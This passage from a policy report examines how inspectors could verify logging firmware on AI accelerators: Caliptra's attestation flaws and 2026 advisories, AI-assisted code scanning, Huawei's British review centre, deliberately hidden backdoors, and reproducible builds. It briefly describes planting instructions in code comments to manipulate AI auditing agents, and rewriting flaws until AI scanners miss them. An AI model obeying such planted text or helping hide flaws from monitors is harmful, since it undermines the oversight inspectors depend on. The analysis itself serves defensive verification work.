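The signature check protects Caliptra's own firmware but doesn't establish what code the other processor is running. That processor has been active for a while by the time Caliptra is fully working, and Caliptra can't independently measure its code. If the processor supplies its own digest, it can supply the approved one whatever code it holds, and Caliptra would then sign an attestation containing a false digest. Kisliakov and colleagues concluded that measurement really started with the component that loaded Caliptra's firmware, and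 that an auditor had to count this component as part of the TCB.

They recommended that Caliptra load its own firmware. Chip makers can still use version 2.1 in a passive mode, where the surrounding chip loads the firmware. In the newer subsystem mode, Caliptra loads the MCU's firmware and so can measure it first. MacDonald and colleagues note that the MCU still has its own ROM, which prepares the channel through which firmware arrives. The project provides that ROM as a reference example that each chip maker can change, so an inspector who had read all of Caliptra would still need to see the chip maker's version.

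### Five advisories in 2026

The project published five numbered advisories between June and August 2026. Nvidia's Offensive Security Research team found the flaw described in the first, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), a copy of the official record. The flaw meant Caliptra could accept an update to the MCU's firmware without properly verifying it.

CVE-2026-11835 is more serious for an inspector because it let altered firmware run while attestation still reported the approved digest (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-11835*, 2026). The flaw was in the ROM. The 2023 audit had found another ROM flaw with much the same effect, and the team fixed it, but a later version had this new one.

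The other three vulnerabilities did less damage to attestation. *CVE-2026-6458*, from Croatia's national computer-security team, CERT.hr, describes an integrity check that left out part of the encrypted data. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) covers a flaw, found by an early prototype of MJOLNIR, that let privileged software elsewhere on the chip stop Caliptra from working. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) concerns permission to open a chip for debugging, which Caliptra failed to tie to a single device.

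| Flaw | Consequence | Affected versions | Repair for finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | An MCU firmware update could escape proper verification | Runtime 2.0.0 to 2.0.1, and 2.1.0 | Firmware update |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Changes to some encrypted data could go unnoticed | Runtime 2.0.0 to 2.0.1, and 2.1.0 | Firmware update |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Privileged software could stop Caliptra from working | Runtime 2.1.0 | Firmware update |
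| CVE-2026-11835 | Altered firmware could run under the approved digest | ROM 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 | None for the ROM |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Debugging permission for one chip could open another in the same group | ROM 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, and 2.1.0 to 2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0 to 2.0.1, and 2.1.0 | Firmware update for part of it |

The project scored CVE-2026-11835 at 5.6 out of 10, or medium. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), in the American government's vulnerability database, repeats that score and adds none of its own. The score is moderate partly because an attacker must first control the MCU's firmware. That requirement is a real obstacle for a criminal who breaks into a cloud company, but hardly one for the chip maker, which writes that firmware. An inspector who distrusts the chip maker should therefore treat the flaw as much worse than medium.

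Every chip built with ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1 will have this flaw for as long as it runs. ROM 2.1.2 helps only chips not yet made. There may be few affected accelerators, or none, because version 2.1 dates from autumn 2025 and a chip usually takes a year or more to go from finished design to sale. The advisory lists no products, so an inspector would have to ask each vendor which ROM it used. If a chip did contain the flawed ROM, the inspector could exclude it from the agreement or look for separate evidence of what the MCU was running, which attestation should have shown.

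Inspectors would also have to be careful about where they got version numbers. OSV is a public database that converts official records automatically. Its *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists the ROM flaw as fixed in version 2.1.1, but the official record lists that version as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) contains a similar error for version 2.0.1 of the runtime. A government that used OSV's data to decide which chips to accept would approve a ROM that can run altered firmware under a good digest.

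### Fixes without advisories

Most of Caliptra's flaws never received an advisory. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed all 295 changes the project merged between a March 2026 release of the version 2.1 firmware and late October, and counted 34 fixes for security-relevant flaws. Five fixed flaws with CVE numbers, 22 fixed flaws without them, and seven strengthened existing protections. At least ten of the 34 involved the ROM.

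Some of the unnumbered ones directly concern attestation. In one case, Caliptra stored a digest supplied by the command's sender instead of the digest it had verified. In another, its measurements omitted the chip's operating mode. An inspector who followed only the advisories would have missed both, but anyone could find them in the project's public list of changes. Nvidia publishes no such list for its closed GSP firmware.

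Thirty-four flaws in 37,000 lines is about one per 1,100 lines, so at that rate a 3,000-line logger would have about three. It should have fewer, since it accepts one fixed message while Caliptra accepts more than 100 commands. But Rust alone wouldn't make it safe, because 15 of the 34 flaws were mistakes about who may do what, whether a signature is valid, or whether something has changed since Caliptra checked it, and Rust's compiler doesn't catch those.

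### Who has looked

Rivals can check this code and have found flaws in it, which is better evidence than a vendor's promise. However, Nvidia helps to run Caliptra and would have had the source even if the four companies had not published it. Microsoft paid for the 2023 audit, and MacDonald and three colleagues worked on MJOLNIR while at Google. None of those who found flaws is a government or has much reason to distrust the founding companies.

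Chinese or Russian engineers may have read every line of Caliptra's published code. But a government that found a serious flaw in American chips might keep it secret for its own use, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it found nothing, found something or never looked. An inspector who wants to rely on a review would have to do one, or at least know who did one and what it covered.

AI has made this far cheaper. MJOLNIR's agents read the source files, debate each suspected flaw and then write a test to demonstrate it. One scan of Caliptra's runtime firmware with Google's Gemini 4 Argon cost about $31. Across Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third open project called OpenPRoT, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as new security-relevant flaws, although 37 of these came from repeated scans of the same code and may include duplicates. A government could run the system on its own computers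 with an open-weight model, without revealing what it was examining.

A clean scan is still only weak evidence that no flaws remain. When MacDonald and colleagues tested the system on the 34 known flaws, it found 17 with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. In five repeated scans with Flash, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan, so a sixth scan would probably have found more.

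Human experts weren't consistent either. When more than one Caliptra maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed about half the time on whether it was a real flaw, even though they worked on the same project with the same published threat model. One maintainer cared more about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, and another gave more weight to missing safeguards. Reviewers from two hostile governments would probably need to agree in advance on what counts as a flaw, or they could argue about every finding.

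MacDonald and colleagues also assume that the code MJOLNIR examines contains nothing meant to manipulate its agents, such as instructions hidden in comments. An inspector can't assume this, because a vendor that planted a trigger might well try to manipulate the agents too. Inspectors could strip out the comments first, but they would still be using a tool designed to find mistakes by honest programmers.

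### OpenTitan and AMD's SEV firmware

OpenTitan applies the same idea to a separate chip. *SYNFI* (2022), a study of its resistance to physical attack, calls it the first open-source root-of-trust chip. The British non-profit lowRISC maintains it, with backing from Google and others, and it now ships in Chromebooks. Outsiders can more easily buy and study a separate chip than a block inside an accelerator. But a separate chip is further from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so a logger built on OpenTitan would have to rely on counts from the vendor's circuits.

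MJOLNIR found eight confirmed flaws in OpenTitan, three in its early firmware and five in the RTL. Publishing the circuit matters too, because a firmware update cannot repair RTL flaws once the chip is made.

OpenTitan's source is also hard to judge without an explanation of its design. The early firmware represents true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0, and checks some values again immediately after matching them. These measures make it harder for an attacker to get past a security check by disturbing the chip to flip one bit, but without an explanation they look like clumsy or even suspicious programming. A vendor that published a logger without its design notes would leave foreign reviewers to worry about many such oddities.

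In August 2023, AMD published source code for its SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization) firmware, which runs on a security processor inside its server chips. SEV encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine so that the cloud operator can't read it. Customers were already using the chips when AMD published the code, so the release is a closer precedent than Caliptra for a vendor that wants to add logging to existing accelerators.

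It was also a narrower release. AMD alone controls the code, and it did not publish the ROM or the RTL beneath it. The chips run only firmware that AMD has signed, so a customer who compiles the source can't install the result unless AMD signs it. A distrustful customer can read the code but needs another way to confirm that the signed binary was built from it.

### Help for attackers, and trade secrets

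The usual objection to publishing a security design is that attackers can read it too. *SYNFI* raises this objection about OpenTitan and concludes that designers must rigorously verify an open chip's protections. The objection is strongest for ROM, because when the project fixes a ROM flaw in public, it also shows attackers where to look in every chip with the older version. MacDonald and colleagues withheld details of their new findings partly because finished chips can't always receive a fix. Cheap AI scans help both inspectors and attackers find flaws.

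Secrecy does not keep attackers out for good, though. In 2018 outside researchers revealed an unfixable flaw in the closed boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra chip, which Nintendo used in its Switch console. More importantly, secrecy does not protect against the parties that an inspector of AI chips fears most, because the vendor already has the design and its government may be able to obtain it. Keeping the source closed mainly shuts out the foreign inspector, who then knows less about the chip's weaknesses than the people who might exploit them.

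A vendor could reduce the risk by publishing the ROM and RTL several months before manufacture, so that friends and rivals could search them for flaws while the vendor could still change the chip. This would delay the vendor somewhat, and a government might still keep the flaws it found to itself. But publishing only after manufacture gives attackers the same information when it is too late to fix the ROM.

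Vendors also object that publication would give away trade secrets. This objection was weak in Caliptra's case because the four companies don't compete on start-up checks or standard cryptography. About 62% of Caliptra's gates go to cryptographic circuits and key storage, according to Bryankel. A logger's code for forming and signing entries is similarly standard.

The wiring that feeds the counter is more sensitive because it could reveal how an accelerator divides its arithmetic among its processing blocks, and vendors compete on that. A vendor might publish the whole logger and a definition of what it counts, but keep the wiring secret. To show that the right number reaches the logger, the vendor would then have to let a few outside reviewers examine the wiring in confidence.

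## Source code review by governments and independent laboratories

A vendor that will not publish its firmware can show the source code to a few reviewers in confidence. Governments and large customers have asked for such reviews for more than twenty years, mostly of operating systems, security software and telecoms equipment. A review is evidence for the first of the inspector's four claims, that the source code does what its authors state and nothing else. The strength of that evidence depends largely on the terms under which the reviewers see the code.

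### The terms of a review

Before a review starts, the two sides must agree on who chooses the reviewers, what the vendor hands over, where the reviewers may read it, what they may take away and who sees the findings. The table shows how three common arrangements usually settle these points.

| | Laboratory paid by the vendor | Government reading room | Permanent evaluation centre |
|---|---|---|---|
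| Who chooses the reviewers | The vendor, sometimes from an approved list | The visiting government | The government vets them and the vendor employs them |
| What the vendor hands over | Source code and design documents for one version of a product | Source code for products the vendor selects | Source code, build tools and working equipment for many products |
| Where they read it | At the laboratory or the vendor's offices | In the vendor's room, on the vendor's computers | In a secure building that both sides have approved |
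| What they take away | Working papers, under a confidentiality agreement | Notes at most | Nothing, but the code stays in the building between reviews |
| Who sees the findings | The vendor, which may release a summary | The government, which may tell nobody | The government, the vendor and its customers |

Microsoft, Kaspersky and Huawei have all opened reading rooms for source code, which vendors usually call transparency centres. The main limit on these reviews is time. Three reviewers who each read 100 lines an hour for two 40-hour weeks can read 24,000 lines in total. That is enough to read a 3,000-line logger eight times, but it is less than 1% of a three-million-line program.

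Visitors also have no proof that the code on the screen is the code the vendor ships. They could at least compute a digest of all the files and take it home. The digest is 32 bytes long and reveals no trade secrets, but two governments could compare their digests to check that the vendor had shown them the same code.

Vendors also worry about who the reviewers are. In 2017 Reuters reported that Russia was requiring Western companies, including Cisco, IBM and SAP, to let Russian-approved laboratories inspect the source code of some security products before sale. Symantec stopped cooperating because it thought one laboratory was too close to the Russian government. In the case of Kaspersky, a Russian company, the vendor itself was distrusted. It opened its first transparency centre in 2018, but the American government banned sales of its software in 2024, mainly because Moscow could give the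 company orders, a risk that reviewing its current source code can't rule out.

### Signed summaries from approved laboratories

Without a shared scheme, each cloud company has to ask each vendor for a separate review of the same firmware. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, started its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme in 2023 so that one review could serve every customer. The vendor picks a laboratory from an approved list, pays it and gives it the source code. The first laboratories on the list were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, which carried out the Caliptra audit. SAFE defines three review scopes of increasing depth, so a customer has to check which one the vendor chose.

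The laboratory gives its full findings to the vendor, which can fix flaws before the laboratory issues a short report. The laboratory signs this machine-readable report, which lists the firmware's version and digest, the scope of the review, and a severity score for each flaw the vendor has not fixed. A cloud company can compare the digest with the one in a chip's attestation and refuse any firmware that no laboratory has reviewed.

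Inspectors could adopt this format for logging firmware, but they would want to see the repaired flaws as well, because these help to estimate how many the reviewers missed. Suppose two laboratories review the same code separately. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second laboratory found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws there are:

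N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the laboratories found 25 different flaws, which leaves an estimated five undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the laboratories worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. Deliberately hidden flaws will be harder to find than most, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many of them remain.

A laboratory that depends on vendors for income also has some reason to be lenient with them. The first three laboratories are all American or British. A Chinese inspector would probably insist on nominating a laboratory of its own, which an agreement between governments could allow.

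### Google's reviews with AMD and Intel

A large enough customer can have its own engineers review a vendor's firmware. Google sells cloud services that rely on AMD and Intel processors to keep each customer's data secret, even from Google. In 2022, Google and AMD published a joint review of the firmware on the security processor in AMD's server chips. The source code was not yet public, but Google's engineers had access to it and also tested the hardware, and AMD fixed 19 flaws.

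A review with Intel followed in 2023. Over nine months, Google's engineers considered 81 possible ways to attack Intel's equivalent technology, Trust Domain Extensions. They confirmed ten vulnerabilities and prompted five further changes to strengthen the design. In the most serious vulnerability, a privileged loading program mishandled interrupts as it returned control to untrusted software. This could have let an attacker run code with the loader's privileges.

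These reviews show that chip companies will let outsiders examine closed security firmware, and that skilled outsiders can find problems the companies' own engineers missed. But Google and the chip makers both wanted a product that cloud customers would trust, and neither had much reason to suspect the other of planting flaws.

A review can miss flaws outside its main focus. In 2025 Google researchers disclosed that many AMD processors would accept forged microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. AMD had protected its microcode signatures with an example key printed in a public standards document. The flaw was not in the security processor's firmware, which the 2022 review had concentrated on.

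### A Huawei laboratory under British supervision

The fullest public record of a government reviewing a foreign vendor's code comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment was already in many British phone and broadband networks.

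Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, but the British government decided who could work there. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their applications. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

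From 2014 the Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, HCSEC, government departments and telecoms operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ decided if members disagreed, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Every year security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. They reported no major concerns, though Huawei was often late in supplying equipment. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of HCSEC's nine hardware requests.

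When the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) moved to new premises in 2018, both British officials and Huawei's headquarters had to approve the building. British officials checked that it was secure enough for the centre's work, and Huawei's headquarters checked that it was secure enough to hold all of the company's source code (*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, 2019).

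HCSEC normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the details while British networks protected themselves. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* records that this happened in 2019. The delay is understandable, but it could leave Huawei equipment in other countries exposed, because Huawei can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. GCHQ also spies on foreign communications, so it might have its own uses for such a flaw.

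The equivalent for AI chips would be a laboratory in China that Nvidia owned and paid for, with staff vetted by Chinese intelligence and a board on which a Chinese official made the final decisions. The staff would have Nvidia's source code and would sometimes learn of flaws before Nvidia did. The US government seems unlikely to agree to this for all of an accelerator's firmware. It might agree for a small logger that contained no trade secrets, particularly if the laboratory had to report every flaw to the vendor by a deadline.

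### What the reviewers found

HCSEC ended 2019 with 39 staff and completed 42 product evaluations that year, an average of less than one person-year of work per product. The staff depended on automated tools because the products' code was too large to read in full. They still reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and considerably more in 2019.

Many of these flaws were elementary, such as default passwords and memory errors in code that anyone on the network could reach. HCSEC's best-known finding concerned OpenSSL, a free library that programs use to encrypt their connections. A product should contain one up-to-date copy, so that its developers can fix a newly discovered flaw in one place. In one version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations, HCSEC found 70 complete copies of four different OpenSSL releases, and 304 partial copies of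 14 releases. A later version had six complete and 17 partial copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

HCSEC had more work because it had to analyse each version of the software. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base-station software between them. Huawei said they all came from a single global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had seen no evidence of this, so HCSEC could not use reviews done in other countries. An agreement on AI chips could avoid this problem by requiring one version of the logger for all customers.

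In 2018 the board told the government's national security adviser that it could provide "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei's equipment. It reached the same conclusion in 2019 and 2020. The board could give even limited assurance only because the NCSC, through HCSEC, understood the equipment's defects fairly well and could tell Huawei how to fix them if necessary. It did not expect to give the same assurance about products HCSEC had not yet examined.

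### Source code that nobody could match to the product

A more basic problem was that for years HCSEC couldn't show that the source code it was reading was the code running in British networks.

It first tried to match the two in 2011, by building a product from the source and comparing the result with the binary that Huawei shipped. This failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all the source code, and had done so by the end of 2017. The new packages all contained more code than the old ones.

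HCSEC had the full source code and found that Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. Some of its tools produced different output from the same input. The computers that ran the builds still held files from earlier jobs, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. By the 2018 report, Huawei and HCSEC could repeat the build of one of their four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment. But no British operator could use that version, because it depended on other software their networks did not have.

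By the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this "a bespoke project", meaning that Huawei had made a special effort for Britain instead of fixing its normal process. The NCSC doubted that the effort would last. Huawei promised to make matching possible for the official releases of all carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020. According to the 2021 report, Huawei met expectations for eight product builds during 2020.

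An Australian commentary, The Strategist's *Huawei*, argued that much of HCSEC's security testing might therefore have been irrelevant to the equipment in use. That is a fair criticism of the source code review, but HCSEC also tested working equipment and examined binaries directly. For example, it counted unsafe memory operations in the binary from a base-station board that handled public traffic. The unmatched source was a bigger problem for finding a deliberate backdoor. Careless programmers probably leave similar mistakes in every version, but a company could leave a backdoor out of the code it sent to Banbury.

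### Removal from 5G networks

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and to limit its share of the rest to 35%. In July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

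The government blamed new American sanctions, which in May had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. It did not claim that HCSEC had found a backdoor. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products, perhaps with new and untested tools, and doubted that HCSEC could ever gain confidence in the results. The sanctions also stopped Huawei from sending HCSEC some of the designs and binaries it needed for its reviews, because HCSEC belonged to a company on the American sanctions list. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

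The UK government made the removal a legal duty for 35 operators in October 2022, and in *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) it again gave the effect of the sanctions as its reason. On the same day it sent Huawei a notice listing all its reasons for considering the company a national security risk, including the sanctions.

In ten years, HCSEC found hundreds of flaws that British operators could repair or guard against. It also discovered that Huawei's source code was incomplete and its builds unrepeatable, which Huawei's assurances would not have revealed. It was much less successful at changing how Huawei wrote software. Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, and by 2021 it was fixing the individual problems HCSEC reported. But the HCSEC Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

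It is also unclear how much worse Huawei was than its competitors. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* pointed out that Britain may have examined Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's. A vendor that opens its code will look worse than one that keeps it closed, even if the two are equally careless. Huawei accepted a decade of inspection and published criticism and still lost Britain's 5G market. Nvidia might reasonably ask what it would get for accepting the same, so an agreement would have to offer vendors something definite, such as access to a market for as long as they cooperate.

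A Chinese laboratory reviewing American firmware would be subject to American export law. The US government could stop the review by refusing a licence to send the source code, and China could not overrule the refusal. The two governments would need to exempt the review from export controls in advance.

Even a well-run review can become less open over time. In 2019 a minister told Parliament that details of what HCSEC had and had not evaluated were commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*. HCSEC kept working after 2021, but its annual reports stopped appearing, so outsiders could no longer follow what it found. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributed the halt in publication to a decision by Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary.

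### Flaws written to look like accidents

The NCSC wrote in 2019 that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, and Huawei quoted the sentence in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). The NCSC may well have had intelligence to support this view. The code alone could hardly have settled the question, because a state that wanted a backdoor in the equipment would want the backdoor to look like a mistake.

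Two of HCSEC's findings show how hard it is to tell. Programs constantly copy data from one part of memory to another, and a safe copying function takes an extra number, the size of the destination, so that it can refuse to write past the end. Huawei's rules required the safe functions. But in the base-station software HCSEC found definitions of this kind:

`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

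This makes the compiler replace every call to the safe function with the unsafe one and discard the size limit, `destMax`. A reviewer reading the rest of the program would see only the safe name. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice to get round the rules. In the other case, when Huawei fixed a set of critical flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that switched off the product's secondary defences. The board put this down to a lack of security awareness, though either piece of code would have been useful to a saboteur.

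In the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, entrants write a short, readable program that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. The best entries have a flaw that would pass for an honest mistake if someone found it. The 2015 contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, was about arms control. Entrants had to write software that compared the radiation from an object with that of a real warhead, and make it accept a fake.

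Linus Åkesson won with a program in which two files used the name `float_t` for two kinds of number. It meant an 8-byte number in the file that stored the measurements, but a standard header file made it a 4-byte number in the file that compared them. The comparison therefore read each 8-byte number as two unrelated 4-byte numbers and stopped halfway through the data. Every line looked normal, and a reviewer could find the error only by checking what `float_t` meant in each file.

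The contest shows that a capable programmer can hide a flaw in a few dozen lines of code and have a believable excuse ready, and there is far more room to hide one in a 3,000-line logger. The contest doesn't measure how often reviewers miss planted flaws, because the judges knew that every entry had one.

Accidental bugs are easier to find than planted ones because programmers repeat the same kinds of mistake, so reviewers know what to look for and their tools are built to detect it. Many accidental bugs also cause crashes or wrong answers in ordinary tests. Someone planting a flaw can choose a kind that the tools don't detect, put it where reviewers are least likely to look, and make it harmless until a secret trigger activates it. If a reviewer still finds it, the vendor can apologise, fix it and plant another in the next version.

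Real cases suggest that reading the code sometimes works, but slowly. In 2015 the network-equipment company Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The code included a master password that looked like ordinary debugging text and had been in the product for about two years. In 2003 somebody inserted a line into a copy of the Linux kernel that would have given an attacker full control of the machine, by using one equals sign where a comparison needs two. The developers noticed the change because it was missing from their main records, and only then read the line closely.

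An inspector can avoid arguing about intentions by refusing any code that the reviewers cannot fully explain. The agreement could ban redefinitions like Huawei's, require a single definition for each type of number, and treat confusing code as a defect whether or not anyone can exploit it. A vendor would have to rewrite most of a large body of existing firmware to meet these rules, but could write a new logger that does one simple job to meet them with little extra work.

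### What AI changed in 2026

HCSEC needed dozens of specialists with rare skills and top-level clearance. By 2026 a government could start a review with far fewer resources. MJOLNIR, the AI system that found flaws in Caliptra, scanned that project's runtime firmware for about $31. One person would need about 17 years to read three million lines of code. An AI review of the same code would cost $30,000 at $10 per thousand lines, which is probably several times the Caliptra scan's cost per line.

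The low cost of scanning code with a model matters most where the parties distrust each other. Two hostile governments don't have to agree on one laboratory, because each government can scan the code with its own model without revealing its methods. To do this in a reading room, each would need to bring a computer powerful enough to run its model. The vendor would presumably insist that the computer stay there afterwards, because its memory would hold the source code.

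AI is less help against planted flaws, because a vendor could run every public model on its code before the review and keep rewriting a hidden flaw until none of them reported it. MJOLNIR found only half of the known Caliptra flaws in its main test, and those were honest mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. Inspectors could use a private model that the vendor had never seen. They could also insist on the right to scan the same source again in later years, when better models exist. The vendor would then have to preserve the code, and inspectors could use the digest they took home to check whether it had changed.

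The same tools make a review riskier for the vendor. A foreign official with two weeks in a reading room could once read only a small part of a large program. With a good model, the official might now leave with a list of exploitable flaws from all of it. Even an incomplete list could help an attacker, who needs only one flaw that works, though an inspector needs to find every flaw that could falsify the log. Vendors may therefore tighten their terms for reviews even as the tools make reviews more useful.

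Repair has not sped up nearly as much. Engineers still have to confirm each finding before fixing it, and equipment already in use takes even longer to repair. Huawei's products in Britain relied on an old operating system that was about to lose its normal support. Repairs to the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life and 25% still needed work.

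Fixes need reviewing too, as Huawei's repair to its broadband equipment showed. An inspector who scans a logger every month will often know of flaws that the vendor has not yet fixed on chips already in data centres. The agreement would have to specify whether, and for how long, log entries from those unfixed chips still count.

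## Matching the shipped binary to the reviewed source

For years the British centre that reviewed Huawei's code couldn't match it to the binaries in use. An inspector can do this if the vendor offers a reproducible build, but most software doesn't compile to the same bytes every time unless its developers have worked to make it do so.

### From source to digest

A build tends to pick up details of the computer it runs on. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones. In C, `__DATE__` puts the compilation date into the program, and `__FILE__` puts in the source file's path. Different disks can list the same files in a different order, which may change the order in which the build tools process them. Archive files record when each file was made and who owned it. Some compilers generate random names, and a tool that doesn't clear memory before writing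 it out will write whatever was there before.

Any of these changes the digest completely, although most have no effect on what the program does. A vendor that wants outsiders to repeat its build therefore has to control them:

1. The vendor names the exact source revision, and everyone checks the digest of what they download.
2. It lists every tool and library the build uses, with a version and a digest for each, and the settings for the compiler.
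3. It fixes the surroundings, such as the directory path, the language settings and the order of files. For dates, it sets a standard variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which common C compilers use in place of the clock, as Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, explains.
4. Each party builds the binary on its own clean computer.
5. Each party computes the digest of its result and compares it with the digest of the vendor's binary.

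Developers often do steps 2 and 3 in a container, a packaged copy of an operating system with the tools already installed. Iron Bank, the US military's repository of vetted software, now supports reproducible builds of containers, according to its document *Reproducible Builds*. But a container recipe that specifies the latest compiler will fetch a different one after a new version is released. Stricter build tools, such as Nix and Bazel, make developers identify each input by its digest.

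Even if a build is repeatable, outsiders can't repeat it without knowing what went into it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) studied 34,005 packages from four public software collections, using only information that an outsider could find. Depending on the collection, about 53% to 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package, counting those that differed only in harmless details such as timestamps. The biggest obstacle was working out which source revision the published package came from, and a vendor can remove that obstacle by naming the revision in one line of its release notes.

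### Setting the vendor's signature aside

No government can reproduce the vendor's signature on a firmware image, because only the vendor has the private key. The signed image will therefore never match a local build, so the comparison has to leave out the signature.

Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* compares an official laptop firmware file with a local build of the same version. The two files have different digests. A tool called romscope splits both files into regions and compares them one by one. Only two regions differ, and romscope reports that the firmware matches and that the files were probably signed with different keys.

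It is simpler to keep signatures apart from the code from the start. Caliptra's firmware package puts public keys and signatures in a separate manifest, according to CHIPS Alliance, so anyone who rebuilds the firmware can compare the code alone.

Governments should agree beforehand exactly which bytes to ignore, because someone could hide something in a region that nobody compares. Even a signature field could carry a trigger. If the scheme allows more than one valid signature for the same code, the firmware could check one bit of its own signature to decide whether to halve the count. Reviewers would at least see that the source code reads the signature, which a logger has no reason to do.

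Some products make the comparison impossible because the digest depends on secrets. Wilde and colleagues describe Secret Network, a blockchain platform that runs customers' programs in secure enclaves. Its source is public, but the developers sign the older version's production code with an undisclosed key, and the signature affects the digest that the enclave reports. Protected versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB have a similar problem, because each build generates a new certificate and includes it in the measured code. In all these cases, customers can read the source but have to take the developers' word that the enclave runs it.

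### Three governments and one logger

Suppose an American vendor ships a logger image of 20,576 bytes, made up of 20,480 bytes of code and data followed by a 96-byte signature. China, the United States and Brazil each download the source and the listed tools, build the logger on their own computers and compute

h = H(build(source, tools, settings))

They also cut the last 96 bytes off the vendor's image and compute the digest of what remains.

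If all four digests agree, the vendor shipped what the source and tools produce. An employee who had slipped an extra instruction into the image on the vendor's build machine would have changed the vendor's digest but not the other three. China can rely on its own result and doesn't need to believe the American or Brazilian one. Those two matter mostly to countries that don't build the logger themselves. Those countries would want assurance that the three governments had built the image themselves, since anyone can compute the digest of the vendor's image and report a match. The governments could prevent this by exchanging their digests before the vendor releases its image.

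| Result | Possible explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All three match the vendor | The image comes from the source and tools | Use the digest as the reference value |
| Two match the vendor and one does not | The third government used different tools or settings, someone tampered with its computer, or its compiler is the only clean one | Compare the images byte by byte |
| The three match one another but not the vendor | The vendor left out a detail of its build, or someone altered the image | Refuse the image until the vendor explains |
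| All four differ | The build still depends on something that nobody has fixed | Repair the build first |

If only Brazil's digest differs, the others can't tell why from the digest alone, because either a changed date or a backdoor would change it. Brazil has to hand over its image so that the others can run a comparison tool such as diffoscope and see whether the differing bytes encode a date or change how the logger counts. If Brazil refuses, or can't produce an image with the digest it reported, the others can disregard its complaint.

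They should stop and find the cause of even one unexplained mismatch rather than side with the majority. Brazil might have used a clean copy of the compiler while China and the United States used the same corrupted copy the vendor had.

Reproducing a published binary can be hard, especially for outsiders who don't have the original build machine. Wilde and colleagues tried with Mystikos, a program for running Linux applications in enclaves. They recovered the vendor's directory path from the published binary and built the program there, but the result still didn't match. Changing the type of file system also altered the output, but they never found a combination that worked. With only a digest, outsiders would have to guess at details like the directory path, so an agreement should require the full image.

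Software for pooling such results already exists. In *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026), independent builders each sign a record that links the digest of a build recipe to the digest of its output. A central server had collected more than 150,000 reports when the paper was written. Because the builders sign their own records, the server's operator could hide a record but couldn't forge one. Governments could avoid the risk of hidden records by each keeping a copy of them all.

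The example has a serious weakness because all three governments used the tools on the vendor's list. If the listed compiler secretly inserts code into the logger that halves its count, China, the United States and Brazil will all build the same corrupted image. The four digests will match, and reviewers will find nothing wrong in the logger's source.

### How often builds reproduce

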